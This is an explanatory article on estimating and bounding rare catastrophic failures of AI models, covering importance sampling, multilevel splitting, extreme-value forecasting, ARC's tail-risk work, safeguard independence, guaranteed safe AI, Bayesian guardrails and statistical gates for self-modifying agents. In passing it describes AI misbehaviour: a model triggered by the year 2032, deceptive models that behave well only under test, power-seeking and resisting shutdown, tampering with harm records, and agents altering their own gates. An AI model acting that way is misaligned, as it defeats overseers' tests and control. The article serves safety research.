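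Some inputs don't exist yet at the time of testing. *Low probability estimation* (2025), by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, describes a model that checks in every conversation whether the year is 2032, behaves well if it isn't, and does something completely different if it is. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show the model, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit. Three million conversations from 2026 without a failure would correctly bound the failure rate at 10^-6 for 2026 but give no bound for 2032.

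### Low probability estimation

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model does something too rare for random sampling to reveal. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, formally defined the problem and ran the first comparison of methods on language models. An estimator takes a model, an exactly specified input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output, and estimates the probability that the output has that property.

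Wu and Hilton used small transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, with one, two and four layers. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, and in this experiment the model always output the token with the highest logit. It counted as a "catastrophe" if the model output a particular, randomly chosen token, such as "tree". That output is harmless, but a simple target makes it possible to check the answers.

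Each estimator could run the model about 2^16 (65,536) times. If none of those runs produces the target, the rule of three shows only that the target's probability is below about 5 × 10^-5. The targets had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, so plain sampling would usually find nothing. To get reference answers, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each of eight input distributions, which was feasible only because the models were so small.

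### Importance sampling

Importance sampling methods deliberately make the rare event common, then correct the estimate for that change. Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that 20 fair coins all land heads, which is about 9.5 × 10^-7.

1. They simulate coins that land heads 90% of the time. All 20 then land heads in about 12% of runs.
2. They give each of these successes a weight, which is its probability with fair coins divided by its probability with the biased ones. Here the weight is (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 7.8 × 10^-6.
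3. They average the weights over all runs, counting every other run as zero. Since 12.2% of 7.8 × 10^-6 is 9.5 × 10^-7, the average comes out close to the right answer.

A thousand runs with the biased coins give an estimate with a typical error of about 9%. Getting the same precision with fair coins would take about 145 million runs.

The altered distribution may miss some of the ways the event can happen. Suppose the event is that all 20 coins land the same way up, so 20 tails also count. Coins biased towards heads will almost never produce 20 tails, so the estimate will be half the true value. The results would not reveal the mistake, because the successes that do appear agree closely with one another.

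Wu and Hilton tried two ways of altering the inputs to a language model. Both use gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input would raise the target token's logit. The simpler method chooses the token at each position independently, favouring tokens likely to raise that logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, swapping tokens and favouring swaps that raise the logit. Both methods need the exact probability of each input under the original distribution to calculate its weight. Wu and Hilton had a formula for this because each token in their original distributions was independent of the others, but no developer has one for the requests that real users will send.

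The randomness can also come from the model rather than the input, since a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted the answers to estimate the original model's rate. Stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but makes the model less like the original, which can make the weights erratic. They compared estimates from 500 samples with a reference count from 10,000 ordinary ones. In separate tests on flattery and invented facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. However, a count from 10,000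 samples can't confirm rates much below 10^-4, so this comparison tests efficiency only at rates that ordinary sampling can still reach.

### Quadratic logit decomposition

Wu and Hilton also tried methods that extrapolate from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on random inputs, instead of searching for inputs. The best of these, quadratic logit decomposition, creates many artificial samples by mixing parts of real ones.

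1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations in the final layer, from which the logits follow by a simple calculation.
2. Change the coordinates so that the components of these activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which statisticians call whitening.
3. Split each activation into two parts: a, which lies along a single direction tied to the target token, and b, which is everything else.
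4. Combine every a with every b. This turns n real activations into n^2 artificial ones.
5. Find the share of the n^2 combinations in which the target token has the highest logit.

With 65,536 real samples there are about 4.3 billion combinations, so the smallest nonzero estimate is about 2 × 10^-10. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

The mixing is valid only if a and b are independent, and whitening doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b = a^2. The two are uncorrelated, but a = 1 never occurs with b = 0. Mixing the parts at random would still give that impossible combination a probability of 1/9.

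In Wu and Hilton's comparison, the two importance sampling methods were the most accurate. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, ahead of plain sampling and a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the activations. Hilton concluded in 2025 that methods that search for inputs were performing best, although he still expected methods that analyse a model's internal workings to do better eventually.

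### Adaptive multilevel splitting

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a third technique to the same problem: adaptive multilevel splitting, which physicists already used to simulate rare events. The technique replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones.

1. Choose a score that measures how close a sample is to the event. Parulekar and Liu used the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event happens when the score reaches zero.
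2. Draw, say, 1,000 samples and set a threshold that only the best tenth pass. Record a factor of 1/10.
3. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the survivors. Move each copy at random so that the copies differ, and reject any move that takes one below the threshold.
4. Set a higher threshold that a tenth of the new samples pass, record another 1/10, and continue until the threshold reaches zero.
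5. Multiply the factors together.

Nine stages with a factor of 1/10 each give a probability of 10^-9. This takes fewer than a billion samples because each stage starts from samples that are already partway to failure.

The same arithmetic works for any number of stages, and a thousand would give 10^-1000 for only about 111 times as much work as nine. That answer would be right for the chance that 3,322 simulated fair coins all land heads, since the simulation draws from exactly the distribution in question. For a language model, the answer depends on where the samples come from. Parulekar and Liu sample activations rather than texts, and they draw them from a mathematical curve fitted to the activations that the model produced on real inputs. After a thousand stages, the result would describe a part of the curve far from any observed activation.

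The choice of curve matters a great deal at that distance. On a bell curve, the chance of a value more than about 68 standard deviations above the average is 10^-1000. Parulekar and Liu used a Student-t curve, which gives extreme values more weight. With five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, such a curve gives a chance of about 2 × 10^-9 of exceeding that point. Data could easily distinguish these two curves, but not two that differ only beyond the largest value observed.

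The effect is already visible at moderate probabilities. When Parulekar and Liu fitted a bell curve instead of a Student-t curve, their typical error score was about five times as high. Some of their estimates were also far too low, most noticeably for one of the eight input distributions, which they traced to a poor fit in the tail. They write that their estimates describe the fitted distribution and are not certified bounds on harmful behaviour. An extreme activation may not correspond to any text a user could type.

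### The best method depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu tested their method on the same benchmark, comparing it with quadratic logit decomposition and both importance sampling methods. They used one-, two- and four-layer models and 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the target, so their estimates were exactly zero.

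An estimate of zero is hard to score. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which equals q/p − ln(q/p) − 1 for a true probability q and an estimate p. Under this loss, a tenfold error counts the same at 10^-9 as at 10^-5, and an underestimate counts more than an overestimate by the same factor. But the loss is infinite if p is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that in practice nobody knows the true probabilities, which the methods are supposed to find. Because the adjustment can turn an estimate of zero into a positive number, it may partly explain why importance sampling did so well in Wu and Hilton's study.

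Their replacement, the shifted-power Bregman loss, has two main settings, ε and α. It adds up the error over each probability t between the estimate and the true probability, weighting each t by (t + ε)^−α. A small ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α determines how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about equal, and at α = 2 the loss is nearly identical to Itakura–Saito. The penalty for an estimate ten times too low is then about 4.8 times the penalty for one ten times too high, and for thousandfold errors the ratio is about 168.

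The ranking of the methods changes with α. At α = 1.5, splitting was the most accurate method on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition was better, because it usually overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

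A regulator who fears a missed catastrophe much more than a false alarm might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition. However, its overestimates come from treating dependent quantities as independent, and on a different model the same mistake could make the estimates too low. An engineer who wants a safety margin would do better to multiply the less biased estimate by a chosen factor.

The benchmark also shows that these methods are hard to check. At a true probability of 10^-9, the 4.3 billion reference samples contain only about four successes, so the reference itself has a typical error of about 48%. Below that level, there are too few successes to tell by counting which method is right. An estimator that performs well down to 10^-9 has been tested successfully over about 30 bits of improbability, whereas a probability of 10^-1000 corresponds to 3,322 bits. The results also come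 from tiny models, random strings of tokens and single-token outputs. No one yet knows whether they would hold for a large chatbot that writes long answers to real requests.

### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, took a different approach that works on full-size chatbots. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they asked whether a test with a thousand queries can predict what will happen over a hundred thousand. Their starting point is that a query can be dangerous even if the model refuses it in a test, because the model may comply once in a thousand attempts. The share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour is the query's elicitation probability, and most of the risk often comes from the few queries for which it is highest.

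Jones and colleagues examine how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. They convert each test query's elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction.

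Suppose that in a test the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the worst of 1,000 typically has a probability of 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it is forecast to keep shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Worst elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
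| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

A probability of 10^-6 in a small test can be an early sign of a serious weakness, because a larger group of users will find queries that are more likely to produce the failure.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. With 900 test queries and 90,000 at deployment, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared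 with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when each of up to 500,000 queries gets a single answer. This chance could be high even when no individual query was very dangerous, because many small probabilities added up. The forecasts were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. In multiple-choice tests of behaviours such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, the predicted probability for the worst case was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

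Most of the chemical and biological forecasts concern one exact wording of a harmful answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so software can multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get its exact probability without sampling. The result can be extremely small even for an ordinary answer. If an answer has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 1/10, its probability is 10^-1000. A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording can be far lower than the probability of harm. Jones and colleagues therefore also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched them for keywords that indicate a harmful answer. Their predictions were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability of producing such an answer would exceed one half.

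The forecasts depend on an assumption about the tail. According to extreme value theory, the largest values in a big sample from almost any well-behaved source follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight. They support this by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and by the roughly straight lines in their data. They also assume that the ten highest test scores already belong to the tail, and that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers did.

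These assumptions can fail without any sign in the test. Suppose one query in ten million contains a phrase that triggers entirely different behaviour. A test with 1,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of including such a query, so the line would almost certainly reflect only ordinary queries. The experiments extrapolated at most three powers of ten beyond the test. Going from 1,000 queries to one week of the OpenAI example takes seven, although Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. The study also didn't cover how adversaries change their queries in response to the model.

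### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Developers commonly deal with rare failures through adversarial training. A red team of testers searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer work. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this is insufficient because it removes only the failures that the red team can find. Users may try something new, or search with more resources than the red team had. A model that only pretends to share its developers' aims might also behave well whenever it suspects a test.

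The proposed alternative is to treat the red team's search as a random process and estimate its chance of success, even if it has never succeeded. Such an estimate could be useful even if it were very inaccurate. A harmless model is extremely unlikely to stumble into a complicated catastrophic plan by accident, while a deceptive one might start such a plan whenever it mistook a test for the real world. Suppose the rate in tests is 10^-1000 for the harmless model and 10^-40 for the deceptive one. Failures at either rate would be too rare to see in testing, and neither rate would matter if the real world were just like the tests. But the second rate would show that the model contains a mechanism for causing a catastrophe, which could operate far more often outside the tests.

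The Alignment Research Center uses a similar number to illustrate how an estimate could work. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 of a model's features to be active together, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, and researchers can calculate it without finding an input that activates all 20. Hilton applies this idea to the 2032 example. Testers who can't write a convincing newspaper from 2032 could choose the president's name and other details at random. An estimator might then show that three neurons each check one detail, and that something bad would happen if all three were active. The developer could train that mechanism away without knowing the right name.

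The figure of 10^-40 holds only if the 20 features activate independently. If a single cause activates all of them at once on one input in a hundred, the true probability is 10^-2. The centre's researchers also describe a way this kind of estimate can go wrong. The simplest version of the estimator works through the network one layer at a time, keeping only an approximate description of each layer's activations. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and checks that the two answers match. They always match, but an estimator that doesn't retain the connection between the two answers treats them as separate coin tosses and estimates the chance of a match as one half.

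The method also needs a precise definition of a catastrophe. The centre suggests that a weaker, trusted AI could judge the stronger model's actions, but admits that a deceptive model might choose harmful actions that the weaker AI cannot recognise. The estimated probability of a catastrophe could then be tiny only because the weaker AI missed those actions.

When the centre published this plan, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. In 2025 it set a more concrete goal, which Eric Neyman (2025) describes in *ARC progress update* as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks do. The goal rests on the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that uses the system's structure can do at least as well, provided someone points out the relevant structure. Supporters of the conjecture reason that choosing deliberately what to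 check should never be worse than choosing at random.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this goal for one simple class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a simple function to the results. Wu and colleagues studied MLPs with random weights, as they are before training, and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the average of each activation in each layer, how the activations vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve, all without running the network.

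To study rare events, they made the final function return 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. Their method used as much computing as 5,695 ordinary samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is less accurate than always estimating zero when the probability is below about 2 × 10^-4. The new method's typical error was less than 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 2 × 10^-6, and it remained better than every alternative they tried down to about 2 × 10^-8. By comparison, the rule of three requires three million trials without a failure to show that a probability is below 10^-6.

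The method is reliable only because the weights are random. It assumes that activations nearly follow a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular complicated departures much more important, so the method would need guidance about which ones to track. The method also does worse on deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version Wu and colleagues tested estimated average outputs less efficiently than sampling did.

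The centre eventually hopes to train models directly on such estimates. Ordinary training might never encounter a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, and so might do nothing to prevent it. A developer with a good estimator could make the catastrophe less likely without seeing it happen. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another one using only their estimates. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

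To use the method on a chatbot, researchers would have to identify the structure that training adds to a network and describe the messy distribution of real requests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a staff member at the Alignment Research Center, says the centre doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the first task and has spent very little time on the second.

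## How calculation reaches probabilities that no test can show

A stated probability far below 10^-12 almost always comes from a calculation. An engineer can multiply the failure rates of several safeguards, derive a rate from physics or by counting possibilities, or prove that a system fails only if many separate things go wrong at once. Any of these methods can produce 10^-1000 in a few lines of arithmetic. They all rest on assumptions, most often that certain events are independent, and correct arithmetic doesn't show that those assumptions are true.

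### Multiplying failures

Suppose a developer places ten safeguards between a model and a harmful act, and each misses one harmful attempt in a hundred. The harm happens only if all ten miss the same attempt. If they fail independently, the probability per attempt is (1/100)^10, or 10^-20. Measuring a 1% failure rate takes a few thousand trials per safeguard, but confirming by testing that the whole system fails as rarely as 10^-20 would take 3 × 10^20 trials without a failure. With 500 such safeguards, also failing independently, the calculated probability would be 10^-1000.

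*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of reasoning to get stronger bounds than plain testing provides. Its examples are a self-driving car that detects objects with several types of sensor, and a group of different models that all look for malicious inputs. The paper explicitly requires independence, which can easily fail in both examples. Heavy fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner together, and models trained on similar data may miss the same attack.

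A single fault that defeats several safeguards at once is called a common cause. Suppose that on one attempt in 10,000, an attacker has stolen an administrator's password and switched off all ten safeguards. Each safeguard still fails one time in a hundred overall, so testing each one separately would give the same results as before. But the probability that all ten fail rises from 10^-20 to about 10^-4.

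| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common cause of 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 |
| 2 | 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 1.01 × 10^-4 |
| 10 | 10^-20 | 10^-4 |
| 500 | 10^-1000 | 10^-4 |

From the fourth safeguard on, the developer gains almost nothing by adding more, and would do better to protect the password.

Safeguards can also fail together because the same attempts are hard for all of them to recognise, even if no single fault disables them all. Suppose one harmful attempt in 50 is hard, and each safeguard independently misses half of the hard attempts and none of the easy ones. Each safeguard still misses one attempt in a hundred, but the probability that all ten miss the same attempt is 1/50 × (1/2)^10, or about 2 × 10^-5.

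A developer can look for such connections by testing safeguards together. In a million attempts, two independent safeguards would both fail about 100 times, while two that shared the password problem would both fail about 200 times, which is easy to notice. A common cause with a probability of 10^-10 would almost certainly not appear in the test, yet it would make the probability that all ten safeguards fail ten billion times higher than 10^-20. Anyone who relies on 10^-20 therefore needs a reason to think that all common causes together are rarer than 10^-20, which is as hard to test as the conclusion itself. Without assuming independence, the developer can say only that the probability of all ten failing is no higher than the probability of one failing, which is 10^-2.

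### Counting and physics

Sometimes a designer can build in the independence. If the key that unlocks a system consists of 3,322 random bits, there are about 10^1000 equally likely keys, and a single guess has a 10^-1000 chance of being right. This figure depends on how the software chose the key. If it computed all 3,322 bits from a 32-bit starting number, only about 4.3 billion keys are possible, and a guesser who knows the software has a 2.3 × 10^-10 chance of being right.

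Physical laws can also give tiny probabilities. A magnetic memory cell stores a bit as a direction of magnetisation, and an energy barrier separates the two directions. Heat occasionally supplies enough energy to flip the bit. The chance on each attempt is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. A barrier of 13.8 kT gives a chance of 10^-6, and one of about 2,303 kT gives 10^-1000. Engineers can check the formula at high temperatures, where flips are common, and extrapolate to lower ones. The formula covers only flips caused by heat, so a full estimate has to add the rates of flips from other causes, such as cosmic rays and electrical faults.

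### Proving that failure takes many faults

With a proof, we can derive a tiny failure probability from a moderately low error rate. Suppose a program executes a million instructions, and each has a 10^-15 chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one error is then at most 10^-9. If someone proves that the program still gives the right answer when any single instruction goes wrong, a failure takes at least two errors. There are about 5 × 10^11 pairs of instructions, and if errors are independent, the chance that both instructions in a given pair go wrong is 10^-30. The failure probability is therefore at most 5 × 10^-19.

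A proof that the program survives any ten errors would lower the limit to about 2.5 × 10^-107, and a proof that it survives any 94 would lower it to below 10^-1000. But the calculation multiplies error rates, which assumes that errors occur independently, so a voltage drop that corrupts a hundred instructions at once would invalidate it.

### The argument over 10^-100

In 2013, users of the online forum LessWrong argued about whether an AI that rewrites itself needs probabilities like these. The argument began with Yudkowsky's (2013) post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced a draft paper on AI systems that approve the construction of very similar successors. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that keeps modifying itself will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually if each modification carries an independent chance of one. He concluded that statistical tests,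 such as average performance on a set of problems, are unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that interprets the AI's goals.

He thought something like mathematical proof might be suitable, because a proof is as reliable as its axioms. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false, then a billion modifications proved safe from those axioms carry a total risk of about 1%. If each modification instead had an independent 1% risk, at least one would almost certainly fail. Shared failures are an advantage here because a series of modifications is safe only if every one of them is. They are a disadvantage in a set of safeguards, which protects people as long as one safeguard works.

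One commenter asked why statistics wouldn't be enough, and wrote that many statistical methods give something close to a proof, such as a bound of 10^-100 on the probability of failure. A defender of the post asked what method could give that bound for a general problem without trying 10^100 examples, but conceded that this is possible in mathematics when every faulty object has an independent 50% chance of revealing its fault on each trial.

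Checking the multiplication of two large tables of numbers is one example. If a program's answer contains any error, a simple check with a random column of zeros and ones exposes it at least half the time. A wrong answer has less than a 10^-100 chance of passing 333 such checks, and less than a 10^-1000 chance of passing 3,322. A few thousand checks are enough because a theorem guarantees that each one has at least a 50% chance of exposing any possible error. No theorem guarantees anything similar for the flaws of an AI, which might appear in half of all tests or in one test out of 10^50.

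The defender added that even 10^100 examples would help only if their distribution matched that of real situations to the hundredth decimal place. The first commenter replied that the number of samples needed depends on the guarantee. Far fewer can give that level of confidence that two averages differ by at most 0.01, as long as the samples are not too dependent.

The commenter was right about the arithmetic. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average of about 1.2 million independent samples has at most a 10^-100 chance of being more than 0.01 away from the true average. Lowering that chance to 10^-1000 takes only 11.5 million samples. But this is the chance of misjudging an average, and an average is little help in detecting rare disasters. A catastrophe that happens once in a million runs changes the average score by at most 0.000001, so we could be almost certain that a system passes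 this test when its failure rate is still 10^-6.

The commenter also argued that neither proof nor statistics would work on a problem with no structure at all, and that statisticians should be able to use any structure that is enough to prove something. The defender agreed to accept a failure probability of 10^-100 per modification from any statistical method whose assumptions were true, but doubted that anyone could ensure they were. The only way the defender knew to reach such a figure was to reason logically about transistors that rarely fail, with a proof that the program survives any one wrong instruction. At the error rates in the example above, a program that survives one wrong instruction still has a failure probability of 5 × 10^-19, so the proof would have to cover about ten wrong instructions to reach 10^-100.

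### Hardware, and whether anyone needs 10^-100

According to a further comment, even a program that only checks proofs will fail on current hardware with a probability far above 10^-100. Later measurements support this. In 2021, engineers at Google reported finding a few processor cores per several thousand machines that computed wrong results without signaling an error. One core made a mistake when it encrypted data and exactly reversed the mistake when it decrypted them. A test that did both on that core therefore found nothing wrong, but decrypting the data on other machines produced gibberish.

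Suppose one machine in a thousand has such a core, and the core accepts one false proof in a billion. The chance that this defect alone causes a machine to accept a false proof is then 10^-12. Requiring nine different machines to accept the proof would lower that chance to 10^-108 if their errors were independent. But if all nine run the same proof checker, a bug in it could make them all accept the same false proof.

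The demand for 10^-100 was also much stricter than necessary. If an AI modifies itself a billion times and its designers accept a total risk of 1%, the union bound allows each modification a risk of 10^-11. Even if an AI had modified itself every nanosecond since the Big Bang, the same total would allow about 2 × 10^-29 per modification. Designers who don't know how many modifications there will be can allow less risk for each successive one. If modification number k is allowed a risk of 1% divided by k(k + 1), the total never exceeds 1%, however long the series, and the billionth modification is still allowed about 10^-20.

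Another commenter objected that the risks needn't add up, because a later version of the AI might find and fix an earlier version's bugs. That is plausible for most bugs, but an AI whose goals have changed may not see the change as a bug. Yudkowsky's conclusion about testing also holds under the weaker requirement. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is at most 10^-11 takes 3 × 10^11 trials without a failure, and the AI would need a new set of trials for each modification.

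In a related discussion, a commenter proposed a statistical alternative to bounding each step separately. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 describes the AI's state, with 0 meaning catastrophe, and no modification lowers the score's expected value. An AI that starts at 0.99 then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 0, no matter how many modifications it makes. Critics replied that this restated the goal, since nobody had said what the score should measure or how to guarantee that its expected value would not fall. The mathematics behind the proposal, which is closely related to Ville's principle about gamblers, now underlies most of the certificates for self-modifying agents.

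### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader programme for calculated safety called guaranteed safe AI, which they compare with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They argue that tests alone cannot do the same for advanced AI.

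A guaranteed safe system has three components, which an AI that runs a chemical reactor can illustrate.

1. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the reactor, it includes how the temperature responds to each valve and how often valves stick.
2. The safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable and how rare they must be. Here it might require that the reactor overheat with a probability below 10^-8 a year. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society choose such limits through collective deliberation.
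3. The verifier checks the AI against the specification, using the world model. It produces a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation, in a form that others can audit.

Suppose the verifier proves that, whatever the AI does, the reactor overheats only if three valves stick in the same hour. If each valve sticks with a probability of 10^-4 an hour, independently of the others, the reactor overheats with a probability of at most 10^-12 an hour, or about 9 × 10^-9 a year. The calculation shows that the reactor meets the specification without anyone having to run it for 10^12 hours.

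The result holds only within the world model. If corrosion makes all three valves stick at the same time and the model leaves corrosion out, the proof is still valid but the real risk is higher than the calculated one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to include every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overstate the dangers. They also allow several world models instead of one. Building such a model seems achievable for a reactor. For a chatbot, the model would have to describe how millions of people might use its answers, and the specification would need a mathematical definition of harm, which they admit is not easy to write.

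### A bound from many theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how to bound the risk when nobody knows which world model is right. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. Following the majority is dangerous, because the member with the true theory may be outvoted. If the committee instead follows whichever member predicts the most harm, it can't underestimate the danger, but it may forbid everything. Bengio and colleagues compromise by giving less weight to theories that fit the evidence badly.

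In their method, each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior probability as data arrive. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the AI keeps observing. This gives a limit on the probability of harm from any proposed action:

true probability of harm ≤ (largest value of posterior × predicted harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

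The AI multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, then divides the largest result by the denominator to get the limit. The limit holds because the true theory is on the list and its posterior is at least as large as the denominator. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 1%, the denominator is 10^-5. To show that an action's probability of harm is below 10^-6, the AI must get a product below 10^-11 for every theory. The chance δ that the limit fails also counts towards the total risk, so this method can't support a claim that the total risk is 10^-20 unless δ is even smaller.

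The prior of a realistic theory can be extremely small. One common rule halves a theory's prior for every extra bit in its description. A true theory that takes 3,322 bits (about 415 bytes) to describe would then have a prior of about 10^-1000. A useful description of the world would be much longer. With δ = 1%, showing that harm is less likely than 10^-6 would require a result below 10^-1008 for every theory. A leading theory with a posterior near 1 would therefore have to predict almost no chance of harm.

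Bengio and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that avoids the division. The AI ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ. The AI then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. However, a small α can keep many alarming theories in the set.

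They tried both bounds in a simple game. In each round, an agent chose one of ten options and received a random reward, but too large a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. A hidden string of ten binary digits, one of 1,024 possibilities, determined the average rewards. The agent learned about the string from its rewards, while a guardrail blocked any option whose estimated chance of explosion exceeded a threshold. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with a small α blocked almost every option, so explosions were rare but the agent received little reward. With α close to 1, they blocked few options and explosions were common.

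Even a guardrail that had access to the hidden string allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10%, because 25 rounds at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one. The game tests the logic of the bounds at risks large enough for us to count explosions, and it can't show whether an estimate of 10^-20 would be accurate.

Outside a game, an AI would probably need a neural network to estimate the posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem. An agent that proposes actions might learn to find cases where the network underestimates harm. The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data until the recording fails, so past data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the AI would keep both theories and could avoid a first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering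 as harmful.

### Certificates for agents that modify themselves

Researchers have since built working gates that control whether an agent can adopt a change to itself. Most of these agents change the software around their language model, such as its prompts, tools and memory, but not the model itself.

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate. In one version, each new test result counts as a bet that the modified agent is better than the current one. The machine accepts the change if an imaginary gambler making these bets turns one dollar into 1/α dollars, where α is the error allowance for that change. By Ville's principle, a change that brings no improvement passes with a probability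 of at most α. If the allowances for all changes add up to 1%, the union bound limits the chance of ever accepting such a change to 1%.

Very small error allowances require surprisingly few samples. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed number of samples. If a change raises the average score by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 860,000 comparisons are enough to accept it 90% of the time with an error allowance of 10^-11. An allowance of 10^-1000 would take about 49 million. This partly supports the commenter who defended statistics in 2013. But the test again certifies only an average, so a change that improves most answers and causes a catastrophe once in a million runs could pass. The comparisons must also use fresh samples from the right distribution, and the agent must be unable to alter the gate.

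*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers changes that fix some tasks and break others. Its gate accepts a change only if the agent improves enough on tasks it used to fail and its performance changes only slightly on tasks it used to complete. As in Statistical Gödel Machines, the union bound limits the total chance of error across all steps. The gate eventually blocks further progress, because once an agent performs almost perfectly, the remaining gains are smaller than the losses and measurement errors the gate has to allow for.

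A gate may also lose its guarantee because the agent influences its own tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system that accepts each modification only within a fixed error budget. The statistical components have published proofs, but Sengupta says nobody has proved that the combination is safe when the agent proposes its own changes and each change affects the data for later tests. With two strong models, the system solved four or five more programming tasks out of 52, but those runs left out the gate for changes to the surrounding software because it took too long, so they don't show how well that gate works.

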